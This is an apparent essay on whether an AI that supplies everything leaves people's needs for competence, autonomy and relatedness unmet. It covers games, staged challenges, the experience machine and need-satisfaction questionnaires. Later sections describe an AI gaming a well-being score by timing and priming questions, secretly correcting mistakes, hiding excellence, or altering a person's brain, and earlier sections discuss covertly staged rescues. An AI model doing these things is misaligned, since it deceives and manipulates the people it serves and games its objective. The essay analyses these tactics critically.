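Players need to understand the rules well enough to know why they lost. Intuitive controls are linked to feeling competent, which gives this some support. A superintelligence could easily invent games too subtle for people to learn from, or change the difficulty in ways they couldn't detect.

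People can see how much they have improved when they practice the same skill for decades. Chess has kept nearly the same rules for centuries, so a woman of sixty can replay the games she lost at twenty and find her mistakes. If an AI gave her a brilliant new game every week, she might be entertained but remain a beginner at each one.

Other people matter partly because relatedness is a need too, but they are hard to supply. The online review *The Grasshopper* objects that even in a utopia where everyone is mentally healthy, there might be nobody who wants to play tennis with you. An AI could introduce people who like tennis to each other, or play against them itself, but it couldn't provide a willing human opponent if none existed.

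In his interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom suggests another way people could help one another. If someone cares about a friend's wishes, and the friend wants her to do a particular thing herself, she has a purpose that the AI can't fulfil for her. He admits that this simple version is a bit hokey, but thinks subtler versions are common, such as keeping up a tradition that requires people to take part. The interviewer gives the example of a wedding speech, which might disappoint the couple if an AI had written it, however good it was.

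No study has properly tested any of these conditions over a lifetime, and nobody has lived from birth to old age with games as their only source of difficulty. The experiments on choice and on Sudoku were brief, and the large study of video games lasted six weeks. The best long-term evidence is for the conditions of lasting skill and other people, because some people play chess or Go with the same friends for fifty years. But they chose the game from many possible activities, and nearly all of them also had school, work or a family that needed them.

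Suits himself imagined that his utopia of games would end badly. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* recounts how the people in Suits's utopia come to think that their lives are scarcely worth living if they are merely games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, then pass a law against using the computers. After a while everyone believes that carpentry is vital, and they go back to playing games in their spare time.

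## Whether it matters that a challenge is staged

The carpenters in Suits's story are happier once they believe that people need their houses. The belief is false, and nothing else about their work has changed. If a false belief is enough to make the work satisfying, an AI wouldn't have to persuade anyone to enjoy games. It could arrange difficulties, make sure they turned out well, and let people think that nobody had arranged them.

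SDT gives no clear reason to object to a staged challenge, since a woman whose robot secretly corrects her repairs still feels effective. Normally a false sense of competence eventually gets tested, when a repair fails while the robot is away. A perfect provider could prevent this. The woman could then feel as capable all her life as someone who really can make the repairs, and no well-being questionnaire would distinguish them. Psychologists identify needs by measuring how people fare, so they can't settle by experiment whether the deceived woman is missing something.

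### The case that the feeling is enough

Most people seem to judge a life largely by how it feels to the person living it. In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) tested how ordinary people use terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life". People's use of all the terms depended far more on the state of mind of the person described than on her outward circumstances.

People may also need very little reason to feel in control. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975), who ran the nursing home experiment a year later, predicted that people would become overconfident in games of pure chance if the games resembled tasks that take skill. In one of her studies, an experimenter sold lottery tickets to people at work and let some of them pick their own. According to *The Deployment of Personal Luck*, those who had picked their ticket later asked nearly four and a half times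 as much to sell it as those who had not. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another of the studies, in which some participants dealt with their ticket over several days and others did so all at once. Everyone could then swap it for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had dealt with their ticket over several days, 64 per cent kept it, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

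Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results, which would otherwise suggest that an AI could make people feel in control by giving them a few buttons that did nothing. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and three colleagues, who tried to reproduce this kind of effect in four experiments and failed each time. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), Klusowski, Small and Simmons ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and concluded that choice generally doesn't cause one. In the first experiment, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received them at random. The choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others at 5.45.

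Klusowski and colleagues also explain how choice can seem to create an illusion of control when it doesn't. Suppose some people already believe that the middle ticket of three is luckier. Those who can choose take it and feel confident, while most of those given a ticket at random get a different one. The choosers end up more confident on average, although choosing changed nobody's beliefs. People in Langer's studies may also have kept a ticket because they liked the football player pictured on it, or because they would have hated to see it win for someone else.

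So meaningless choices probably wouldn't give people much sense of control. Secret correction could, because the woman with the bicycle tries hard and then sees the gears working. She draws a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence, and people could be misled this way even if they were never fooled by Langer's lottery tickets.

Research on couples comes closer to showing that people benefit from help they don't know about. In *Invisible support and adjustment to stress*, Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) asked couples to keep daily diaries while one partner prepared for the bar exam, which American lawyers have to pass. The other partners recorded many acts of support that the examinees didn't, and this unnoticed support seemed to help the most. Bolger and colleagues suggest that knowing about help can make people feel worse, because they may feel indebted or doubt that they can cope.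 That doubt sounds like frustrated competence.

Later studies have been less consistent. *Visible and Invisible Social Support*, a review, concludes that unnoticed support is often better. But *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, a diary study of 67 couples, found that support people noticed also helped if it responded to their needs. *Seeing invisible support* describes results so far as inconsistent. In *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment*, women whose partners gave more unnoticed support had more symptoms of depression. Diary studies also can't easily separate cause from effect, since someone having a terrible day may be more likely to notice her husband's help.

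Unnoticed support is a poor argument for faking people's successes, even if it works as well as Bolger and colleagues think. A husband who quietly does all the shopping doesn't give his wife a false sense of competence, as he would by bribing her examiner, because she still passes or fails the exam herself.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could make you believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. You could choose your experiences, but once inside you wouldn't know they were false. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. He thought we also want to be a certain sort of person, and that someone who had been in the tank for years wouldn't be brave or kind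 or any other sort.

Nozick then considered a "result machine", which gets less attention but is much closer to an AI that provides everything. It produces in the real world whatever result you would have produced, so a novelist who used it would leave behind an actual novel. He found such machines disturbing because they live our lives for us.

In 1989 he added an example without a machine. We wouldn't want our children's happiness to depend on deceptions they never detected, as it would if they were proud of their art because critics and friends pretended to admire it. These children would feel just as competent as real artists.

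Yudkowsky's objection to deceptive help in *Free to Optimize* rests on a similar claim, that people can have preferences about the world as well as about their own minds. For example, someone may want a lover who has feelings, not a convincing puppet. If that person also wants to steer their own life, an AI that cared about what they wanted would have to give them actual control.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on what people want. If a man who grew up with the AI said that a good imitation of control was fine by him, the argument would give the AI no reason to offer him more. Nozick's later view would give it one, because he holds that a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. But he does more to show that most of us desire this connection than to show that people who don't are missing something.

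Most people say they would refuse to plug in to Nozick's experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers found that 84 per cent refused, and Hindriks and Douven found that 71 per cent did. Their reasons weren't always the ones Nozick had in mind. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study didn't accept part of the scenario. Some, for instance, worried that the machine would break down.

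Some people may also refuse because they dislike giving up the life they have. To test this, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent preferred to stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and half preferred to stay even if they were really a millionaire in Monaco. If people cared about reality as much as Nozick thought, most should have left for Monaco. But leaving would also mean losing everyone they knew inside the machine, and it isn't irrational to care about that.

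Weijers tried to remove people's preference for the familiar by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55 per cent of participants said that Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Rowland then changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. One objection, made in the encyclopedia, is that participants had no option to call the two lives equally good. But Rowland had also asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

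These studies suggest that many people think contact with reality makes a life better, but would give it up for enough pleasure. They don't show how much people value that contact, because someone with only a slight preference for reality would still choose it for Boris if he gave up nothing for it.

Other people seem to account for much of reality's appeal. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, found that 42 per cent of 140 Americans thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. When he told another 101 people that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68 per cent thought they should. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to people who find fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life, but Second Life's users know that it is virtual and meet other people there.

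A staged challenge fakes only part of a person's life. Someone whose bicycle repairs are secretly corrected still has a real bicycle and real friends, and is wrong only about what she contributed. People may mind this less than the experience machine, which simulates everything. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changed how people felt but not what they perceived, the share who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. People's reluctance to enter the machine is therefore some evidence against faking their achievements, but stronger evidence against faking their whole lives.

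### A mountain with a safety net

An AI could stage a challenge with or without deceiving anyone. Suppose a woman and her brother want to climb a steep, icy peak, and the AI has an invisible net that can catch anyone who falls.

The AI could tell them about the net. If either of them falls, they float down to base camp and the attempt is over. The climb is openly a game, with the kind of artificial purpose Bostrom describes. They can still fail, and if they reach the top, they got there by climbing. The woman would be right to believe that she can climb the face. She wouldn't find out how well she climbs when a slip could kill her, and she couldn't claim to have been brave. But if the AI had told her everything, she would have nothing unpleasant to discover later. If it had also secretly smoothed the ice, she would be wrong about how difficult the climb was.

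Alternatively, the AI could switch off the net and leave the danger in place. The climb would be as serious as it is for mountaineers now, and artificial only in that someone could have made it safe. If the siblings had asked for this, they would be taking a risk that many climbers already take. The arrangement would be much harder to defend if the AI let them believe that no rescue was possible. Suppose the brother falls to his death, and his sister later learns that the AI watched and could have caught him. This would give her no reason to doubt her own climbing, but she would have good reason to stop trusting the AI and might well hold it responsible for his death.

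The AI could also keep the net ready and say nothing. How badly this deceives the woman depends on whether the AI uses the net. If it never does, she is wrong about the danger but right about her ability. If a foothold starts to break and the AI holds it in place until she has moved on, she will go home with the same memories, but she will think she can climb something she can't.

If she found out about the net, she would have to wonder about every climb she had made. The AI might have a perfect record showing that the net never moved, but she would have to take its word for that after it had deceived her. She might also wonder about things unrelated to climbing, such as whether people really liked her paintings.

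The secret would be hard to keep, because climbers would soon become suspicious if nobody died. If one attempt in a thousand on this mountain would normally end in a death, the chance of 5,000 attempts without one is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 per cent. To keep climbers from finding out, the AI would have to let some of them die or invent deaths.

Yudkowsky considers the trick of pretending that you won't help and then helping anyway when things get bad. He says it didn't work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank, but accepts that a superintelligence might be better at it. Suspicion alone could cause much of the harm. He points out that people will pray to anything resembling a god but don't ask gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it has no exceptions. A climber who suspected that the AI would catch her might put less effort into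 her footwork and more into staying on good terms with it.

If nobody ever found out, the objection to a hidden rescue would depend on why success after a struggle is good for us. In Harvard Gazette's *What is creativity without sweat and tears?*, the philosopher Jeff Behrends says that most theories of well-being agree that a good life usually involves hard work, but disagree about why. On some theories, hard work is good because success feels pleasant, and a hidden rescue would do just as well. On others, it is good to get what you want, so the rescue falls short if the woman wanted to climb the mountain and not just to think she had. Still others value labour that actually pays off, and hers would not have paid off without the rescue once the foothold broke.

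An AI can tell that an open game is the safer choice without knowing which theory is right. The woman can become just as good a climber with a net she knows about. Keeping the net secret adds only the thrill of danger and, if the net ever moves, an achievement she didn't earn. It also risks her confidence in everything else she has done.

### Being needed

The siblings would have left nobody worse off by staying at home, even if their climb were difficult, dangerous and free of deception. Many people want their efforts to help someone. Ryan and Frank Martela have studied the experience of helping others, which is called beneficence, as a source of meaning, although SDT doesn't count it as a basic need. Robert Waldinger, the psychiatrist who directs Harvard's long-running study of adult development, tells the Harvard Gazette that people were proud of awards and promotions, but the sense of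 having done good work that mattered to them and to others was what lasted.

A rescue would be harder for an AI to stage than a difficult climb. Suppose a brother and sister are climbing together and he breaks his leg near the summit. If there is a safety net and both of them know it, the AI can take him home, and his sister has nothing to do. If there is no safety net, she may save his life, but he has to suffer a broken leg for her to be needed. The AI could avoid the suffering by secretly using a robot that looks like a stranded climber. She would feel prouder than she ever had after carrying it down the mountain, even though she had helped nobody.

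In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, considers what people would lose if machines did all the work anyone needed. He first asks whether it would matter that people no longer discovered anything. He imagines learning that an alien had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. We wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, so Lederman concludes that what matters about a discovery is the good it does, not who made it first.

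This is convincing about being first, but it offers little reassurance about AI. Fleming's penicillin saved lives because the alien hadn't shared its own. If the alien had been giving penicillin away in 1928, Fleming's discovery would have saved nobody. An AI that provides everything would be like an alien that gives its penicillin away.

Lederman thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself, and that a world without needed work would lack something valuable. But he argues that most work is bad for the people who do it, and that it would be a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of disease because it deprived you of the chance to be a hero. He expects love, friendship, art and freely chosen projects to more than make up for the loss.

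He still thinks it would be reasonable to grieve. He compares the loss to the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife's parents live. The dialects have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried, or dried and then boiled with seasoning. Even the old people there don't want to go back fifty years, to when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Similarly, he suspects that his own dread comes from growing up among professionals who valued work above almost everything, and that his grandchildren won't share it.

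One reader objected in the comments that only people like academics could build a life around projects nobody needs. Lederman replied that academics are probably worse at it than most people, because they love their jobs. Another reader, who had been retired for four years, said he spent his time on films, books and video games, didn't look for meaning and was happy. He is only one man, but his case shows that not everyone feels this loss.

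Lederman has little evidence for his confidence about future generations. If people evolved to want their group to depend on them, his grandchildren may feel much as he does. His point about narcissism is stronger. A doctor's wish to be needed doesn't give anyone a reason to stay ill, so an AI shouldn't preserve serious suffering even if doing so would make her happier.

Small acts of care may escape this problem. Bostrom suggests that loving parents might leave childcare to a robot that never lost its temper. Lederman isn't sure, because he thinks that when the needs are minor, the value of helping one another might outweigh the robot's greater skill. The climber's brother may want his sister to hold his rope even though the AI could hold it more safely. He could want this without the AI deceiving her or leaving him in danger. They could even keep the net on, so that a badly tied knot would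 only stop them from reaching the summit.

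## How need satisfaction and frustration are measured

It is hard for an AI or a psychologist to see whether someone feels capable or is doing something because they want to, so psychologists nearly always ask people. Kermavnar, Avsec and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment*, counted 31 original questionnaires on psychological needs, 23 of them based on self-determination theory (SDT).

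Some of these questionnaires measure people's surroundings, such as whether colleagues praise their work. Kermavnar and colleagues warn that supportive surroundings don't guarantee good experiences. Even a complete record of the choices and compliments an AI offered wouldn't show whether anyone felt autonomous or competent.

### Scoring a comfortable life

The most widely used measure of need satisfaction and frustration is probably the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, which Chen and colleagues developed for their study of four cultures. They began with 42 statements and kept 24. *Manual of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)* (Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues, 2020) explains how to use it. People rate how true each statement is at this point in their lives, from 1 (not true at all) to 5 (completely true). Each of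 the three needs has four statements about satisfaction and four about frustration, which makes six subscales.

One statement about autonomy satisfaction is roughly that a person's decisions match what they really want, and one about autonomy frustration is that they have to do many things they wouldn't have chosen. For competence, people rate whether they can manage difficult tasks and whether their mistakes make them feel like a failure.

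Suppose a woman called Nora has grown up with an AI that does everything for her. She has close friends and does much as she likes, but she has never had to get good at anything. Her answers might look like this:

| Subscale | Nora's four answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy satisfaction | 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4.00 |
| Autonomy frustration | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1.25 |
| Competence satisfaction | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1.75 |
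| Competence frustration | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1.50 |
| Relatedness satisfaction | 5, 4, 4, 5 | 4.50 |
| Relatedness frustration | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.25 |

Researchers often combine the subscales. To get a single number, they can subtract each frustration answer from 6, so that a high number is always good, and then average all 24 answers. Nora scores 4.0 out of 5, so her life appears to have few problems.

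A separate average for each need is more informative but can still mislead. Nora's competence average is 3.1, close to the middle of the scale. A trainee chef who masters a difficult dish every week while the head chef shouts at her could have the same average, with 4.00 for competence satisfaction and 3.75 for competence frustration. An AI that saw only the combined scores couldn't tell that the trainee probably needs the shouting to stop, while Nora needs something to learn.

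People's scores also form patterns that an average would hide. Hoo and Hodis (2026) found seven combinations of satisfaction and frustration in each of two samples. People with high satisfaction and low frustration did best, but the group with the least eagerness and resilience was generally not the one with the worst friendships.

### Frustrated or merely unmet

Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues expect only a moderate negative correlation between need satisfaction and need frustration, because a need can go unmet without anything thwarting it.

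In *Basic Psychological Needs Under Constrained Autonomy*, Marsh, Ryan and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,950 Australian school leaders, most of them principals. They correlated the six subscales with 64 other measures. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Burnout correlated at 0.49 with autonomy frustration and −0.35 with autonomy satisfaction, so it was more strongly linked to feeling forced than to lacking freedom.

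One of their smaller results is more relevant to Nora. Leaders who looked for more challenges in their work felt more competent (a correlation of 0.31) but reported only slightly less competence frustration (−0.13). This fits the idea that a life without challenges leaves the need for competence unfulfilled rather than frustrated. But the leaders all had demanding jobs, and those who already felt capable may have been more willing to look for challenges.

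When a questionnaire scores only satisfaction and frustration, researchers have to infer that a need is unfulfilled from low scores on both. Some psychologists prefer to ask about unfulfilment directly. *Advancing the Conceptualization and Measurement of Psychological Need States* (Huyghebaert-Zouaghi, Ntoumanis and colleagues, 2020) presents a questionnaire for employees with separate statements for satisfaction, frustration and unfulfilment. The researchers expected frustration to accompany dwelling on work after hours, and unfulfilment to accompany passive problems such as boredom.

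In three samples of French-speaking and English-speaking employees, the answers about unfulfilment grouped separately from those about need satisfaction and frustration. The three states also related differently to job satisfaction, boredom and dwelling on work. The earlier attempt with athletes had been less successful. The athletes' answers about unfulfilment grouped separately when the researchers analysed them with those about either satisfaction or frustration, but not when they analysed all three together.

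Even a good questionnaire about unfulfilment might miss Nora, because it measures the feeling that something is lacking. If she has no wish to improve, she may not have that feeling, and could score low on satisfaction, frustration and unfulfilment even though competence is missing from her life.

Nora's frustration of competence is low, which is what Olafsen and Marescaux found necessary for employees. But their finding can't show whether she is fine, because someone with a job nearly always has something to be good at, and a sample of employees probably contains few people like her.

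### Do the questions work?

A subscale is reliable if people who agree with one of its statements tend to agree with the others. The usual index, Cronbach's alpha, rises towards 1 as the answers become more consistent, and researchers generally hope for at least 0.7. *Basic psychological need satisfaction and frustration in major depressive disorder* reports alphas of 0.64 to 0.89 for the subscales in Chen and colleagues' original study and 0.66 to 0.81 for a German translation. These are decent for subscales of only four statements, though the lowest are a little low for assessing one person.

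The scores are also fairly stable. About half of the Australian leaders took part in both 2018 and 2019, and Marsh and colleagues estimated an average correlation of 0.70 between a subscale's scores in the two years.

It is less clear that the six subscales measure six different things. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people answer similarly. Marsh and colleagues compared three ways of grouping the statements, using an index of fit on which 1 is perfect. Six groups scored 0.99, three groups (one for each need) scored 0.91, and two groups (one for satisfaction and one for frustration) scored 0.80.

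The needs appear to be clearly distinct from one another. Satisfaction and frustration of the same need had an average correlation of about 0.66 in absolute value. The average was lower, at 0.42, when satisfaction of one need was compared with satisfaction of another, or frustration of one with frustration of another.

Murphy, Watts and colleagues (2023) think that even the remaining gap between satisfaction and frustration comes mostly from wording. Every satisfaction statement in the scale is positive and every frustration statement is negative, so answers to the two sets may differ only because people respond differently to positive and negative wording. After analysing eight samples, the researchers concluded that the scale probably doesn't validly measure frustration.

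Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and someone who answers 4 to every item scores 4 on both satisfaction and frustration. If a sample has many such people, high satisfaction will seem to go with high frustration more often than it does, and the two will look more separate than they are. A good fit for six groups of items doesn't rule this out, because the items' wording would produce the same groups.

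The link between frustration and burnout has a similar weakness. Statements about burnout are usually gloomy, so people who readily agree with gloomy statements would score high on both.

Payne and Schimmack (2025) repeated the test and reached the same conclusion as Murphy and colleagues. They think the scale measures three needs, each on a single dimension from frustrated to satisfied, and they caution against interpreting the difference between the two scores. *Investigating the Multidimensionality of Need Fulfillment* found support for the six subscales in samples of 2,301 and 504 adults, but also for one overall dimension of need fulfilment instead of two separate ones.

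If the critics are right, Nora's competence is middling, and her two scores are not evidence of a separate condition. They may well be right about today's samples, but how closely satisfaction and frustration are related depends on whom researchers study. Most people who aren't very capable at something important soon hear about it from a boss, a teacher or a customer, so low satisfaction and high frustration tend to occur together. If an AI did everything, there might be many people with low satisfaction whom nobody had criticised. To measure them properly, researchers would need to word some of the frustration statements positively and some of the satisfaction statements negatively, so that they could separate the effect of wording from that of content.

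### Comparing scores across 32 countries

Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, carried out the largest international test of the scale, with 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages. They checked for measurement invariance, which means that a question works the same way in different groups. Suppose people in two countries feel equally capable, but in one of them saying so is considered boastful. That country would get a lower average, and anyone who took the scores at face value would think its people were less competent.

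Grubbs and colleagues found the same six subscales across countries, languages, genders and sexual orientations, with invariance that ranged from partial to strong. Strong invariance allows researchers to compare group averages. When invariance is only partial, some questions work differently from group to group, so a difference between averages may come from those questions rather than from people's lives, unless researchers adjust for them.

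An AI that looked after the whole world would therefore need to be careful about ranking countries by their raw scores and sending help to the lowest. Comparisons would be more reliable between people who answered in the same language and live in similar circumstances.

The participants were also taking part in the International Sex Survey, and people willing to answer questions about their sex lives may not be typical of their countries. The study also included no one whom an AI had provided for since birth, which is a more serious gap for this report. The questions might work differently for such people, even in a language where the questions work well today.

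### Day by day

People who rate their lives in general have to remember and summarize them. In a diary study, participants answer a few questions every evening, so they have less to remember, and researchers can compare each person's good days with that person's bad days instead of with other people's days.

The manual summarises a study by Kindt and colleagues, who used a six-statement diary version with 70 couples in which one partner had chronic pain. When partners helped because they wanted to, both they and the patients tended to do better, and changes in need satisfaction seemed to account for this. The manual also describes a study of 308 children in 154 families. Children mainly reported more need satisfaction on days when parents, teachers or siblings supported their autonomy more, and mainly more frustration on days when these people were more controlling.

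Results can depend heavily on when people are asked. In another study in the manual, Campbell and colleagues followed 121 students through an exam period. Need frustration peaked during the exams, and need satisfaction was highest afterwards. Had the researchers asked only during the exams, the exams would have seemed purely harmful. The later satisfaction may just have been relief, but some of it could have come from having managed something hard.

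Experience sampling applies the same idea more often. A phone prompts people several times a day to report what they are doing and how they feel. This could show whether Nora feels more capable on the rare afternoons when she tries to cook something herself, which would not be visible in a single rating of 1.75.

Questionnaires that people answer frequently have to be short, which makes them less precise. *Validating the German Short Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale* tested a 12-statement version on people with depression. The overall scores for satisfaction and frustration had acceptable reliability. But each of the six subscales had only two statements, and reliability was quite low for every subscale except the two for competence.

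Diaries also help show what people do to meet their own needs. Behzadnia, Niemiec and van den Bogaard (2025) review studies of "need crafting", or noticing which activities and people satisfy one's needs and then seeking them out. Teenagers who did more of this had better need satisfaction, and they did more of it on days when they felt their parents supported their autonomy. A high score may therefore reflect a person's own efforts as much as the care she receives. If the AI took all the credit for Nora's warm friendships, it might overlook the work she and her friends put into them.

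### What people don't notice or won't say

Nora gave herself low marks for competence, but she could have sincerely given herself high ones, because the scale doesn't define a difficult task. If the hardest thing she has ever done is plan a party, she may believe she handles difficult tasks very well, while a surgeon who has just lost a patient might give herself only a 2.

Survey researchers sometimes correct for differences in people's standards by having everyone rate the same short descriptions of other people. If Nora gave a 5 for managing difficult tasks to a man described as able to boil an egg, her own 5 would be weak evidence that she manages difficult tasks. The researcher would learn what standard she was using, but not what her life would be like with a harder one.

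People may also fail to notice that they lack something they have never had. If an AI kept a man from ever hearing of a cliff path, he could truthfully report that his choices express who he is and that nobody forces him to do anything, and researchers could not learn about the path from his answers.

Some people know what is wrong and don't say it. It is embarrassing to admit to feeling like a failure, and someone who has been given everything might feel ungrateful if they complained. Mixing positive and negative statements helps catch people who agree with everything, but not people who want to seem content, because they will agree with the positive statements and reject the negative ones. In Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship, where some residents are afraid to complain, a questionnaire from the AI would be close to worthless unless people could be sure that the AI would never punish them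 for an honest answer.

Even honest and accurate answers would mostly show correlation rather than causation. Of the 22 studies in the manual's table, 14 questioned people only once, and only one was an experiment. That experiment is useful, but it relied on imaginary parents. Adolescents read about them making a request in a controlling, neutral or supportive way, then reported how frustrated their need for autonomy was.

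As in the surveys of video game players, a good mood could raise all of a person's ratings. A comfortable life might also raise both need satisfaction and well-being without one causing the other. The manual describes one attempt to test this, among poor migrant workers in China and students in South Africa. Those with more need satisfaction reported greater well-being even after the researchers accounted for how safe participants felt. Need scores are therefore less likely to be just a measure of security, but the result doesn't show what happens to people who have never been insecure.

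### Checking the answers

Researchers can check some of what people report against their behavior, as they did when they timed how long people kept working on puzzles during a free period. This measure doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit, but it captures interest in only one activity, and people may also keep going out of guilt.

A test of ability can show that a person's belief in their competence is false, but not that their need for competence is unmet. The woman whose robot secretly corrects her bicycle repairs, for example, might rate herself 5 for being capable at what she does, and then fail to fix a bicycle with the robot switched off.

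Bodily measures come closer to how people feel, but they are hard to interpret. The stress hormone cortisol, which rose in students who met a controlling teacher, may help to detect frustration. It is less promising for detecting a need that is merely unfulfilled. Nora, for example, isn't under any stress, so a low cortisol reading would probably be mistaken for a good sign.

The most informative check on Nora might be to offer her something worth mastering, such as playing the violin or building a boat, and let her decline or stop at any time. If she took it up and a year later felt more capable and more alive than similar people who hadn't yet had the offer, her earlier contentment would look less complete than it did from her average score of 4.0. If she felt no different, that would be some evidence that she hadn't been missing much.

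## What goes wrong when an AI maximises the measure

A psychologist gives Nora the questionnaire to find out how she is doing. If designers told an AI to make her score as high as possible, it would look for the easiest way to raise the score, which might or might not be good for her.

### Combining three needs into one goal

The designers would first have to decide how to combine the three needs, because a plan that improves one often costs something in another. Suppose the AI is considering three plans for Nora. It could do even more for her and arrange more trips with her friends. It could offer her violin lessons, which would take up some of her evenings. Or it could find her an apprenticeship in a boatyard, with long hours and a strict teacher. It predicts these satisfaction scores after a year, on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 5:

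| Plan | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness | Average | Lowest need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More service | 4.50 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 3.83 | 2.00 |
| Violin | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Boatyard | 3.25 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 3.25 |

An AI that maximised the average of the three scores would choose more service and rank the boatyard last. If it maximised the lowest score instead, it would choose the boatyard and rank more service last. If it required a score of at least 3 on every need and then maximised the average, it would reject more service and choose the violin.

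The average also depends on how much each need counts. If competence counted double, the boatyard would score higher than the violin, at 3.63 to 3.56. Researchers haven't settled the weights. Chen and colleagues linked competence to vitality but not separately to life satisfaction, so designers might count it double if they wanted Nora to be full of energy, or leave it out if they wanted her to be satisfied with her life. If they left it out, she would get more service.

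Deci and Ryan would object to any average, because they hold that psychological health requires meeting all three needs and that "one or two are not enough". An average lets the AI offset Nora's lack of competence with more time with her friends, but they think meeting one need can't make up for neglecting another.

Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec found some support for this in 2006. People whose three needs were about equally satisfied reported higher well-being than people with the same total but more uneven scores. That counts against simply adding up the scores, but making balance the goal would be a mistake, because someone who scores 2 on every need is perfectly balanced, and an AI could even out Nora's scores by driving away her friends.

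Maximising the lowest score avoids the trade-off but ignores the other scores. The AI would accept a large loss of friendship for a tiny gain in competence, as long as competence was still the lower of the two. This rule also assumes that a 3 for autonomy is as good as a 3 for competence, and nobody has shown that it is.

A minimum for each need fits Deci and Ryan's claim best, but they don't say how high it should be. In the example, the violin only just meets the minimum. If Nora answered one of the four competence questions one point lower, her score would be 2.75 and the AI would send her to the boatyard. Studies of what employees need to do well could help designers set a minimum, though that minimum might not suit people who have never had a job.

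The same problem comes up when an AI has to weigh one person against another. Heitzig and Potham add up people's power with a formula that gives most weight to those who have least. At one setting, if four people can each choose between two outcomes, giving three of them more power can never make up for taking away the fourth person's choice. A similar formula could combine the scores for one person's needs, as a compromise between the average and the lowest score.

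### Raising the score without improving the life

Even with a perfect rule for combining the needs, the AI would be maximising Nora's answers, and it could change those more easily than by teaching her the violin.

Even if Nora answers honestly, the AI could raise her score by choosing when to ask. Suppose she would rate her competence at 4 on the one evening a week when she cooks and at 2 on the other six. Her real average is about 2.3, but if the AI asked only after she had cooked, it would record a 4. It could also mention her recent successes just before the questions, or tell her how hard it has been working for her.

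The AI could also lower Nora's expectations by making sure she never heard a good violinist, which might make her feel more capable. Lower expectations can be good for people, as when a therapist helps a perfectionist accept work that is merely good. But the therapist does this openly, with someone who knows what excellent work looks like, while the AI would be keeping Nora from knowing what excellent playing sounds like.

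Third, the AI could give Nora easy wins by secretly correcting her mistakes or giving her a stream of tasks that look hard but aren't. Unlike lower expectations, this would get her to do things, and she might enjoy them, but her sense of competence would be false.

Designers could have someone other than the AI ask the questions, at random times, and check Nora's answers against tests of skill. These precautions would help, but only against tricks that somebody has thought of. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes AI agents that achieved the goal researchers had written down instead of the one they had in mind. It recommends distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. A superintelligence trying to raise Nora's score would probably find methods that nobody had anticipated.

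### Changing the person instead

With enough control over the brain, an AI could alter Nora so that she no longer needed competence. Her competence score would still be 2, because the questionnaire measures whether she feels capable, not whether she minds feeling incapable. Removing the need would raise her total only if the AI's designers let it drop competence for people who didn't need it. If they didn't, the AI could raise her competence score to 5 by making her feel capable whatever she did.

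The case for removing the need for competence is stronger than it may seem. People already change what they want, for instance by taking drugs that reduce appetite, and few of us think they betray their true selves by doing so. If the need evolved because skills were useful, that is no reason to keep it once they aren't. If Nora is unhappy because she isn't good at anything, and nobody needs her to be, the need itself might be the problem. Removing it could be more honest than inventing obstacles for her to overcome. And if she understood the change, asked for it and could reverse it, refusing would be paternalistic.

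But the AI might have removed only Nora's desire to be good at things and left the need in place. She might then have less energy for the rest of her life and never think of learning an instrument. She would say she was content whether or not the change had worked.

Her approval afterwards would be no better evidence than the contentment of Pettit's prisoner, because the AI would have caused her to approve. Even a reversible change may be permanent in practice, because she would have little reason to want the need back.

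If the need for competence is part of what makes playing the piano, cooking or chess enjoyable, someone who lost that need might find all of them a little dull. People who didn't care about being capable would also be less likely to learn how to check what the AI was doing.

It could be acceptable for an adult to choose such a change if she had first had a real chance to become good at something and still wanted to be rid of the need. It would be much harder to justify for children, who would never know what they had given up. The suggestion shouldn't come from an AI that is trying to raise a score, because changing Nora may be an easier way to raise it than changing her circumstances.

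### Watching what people choose

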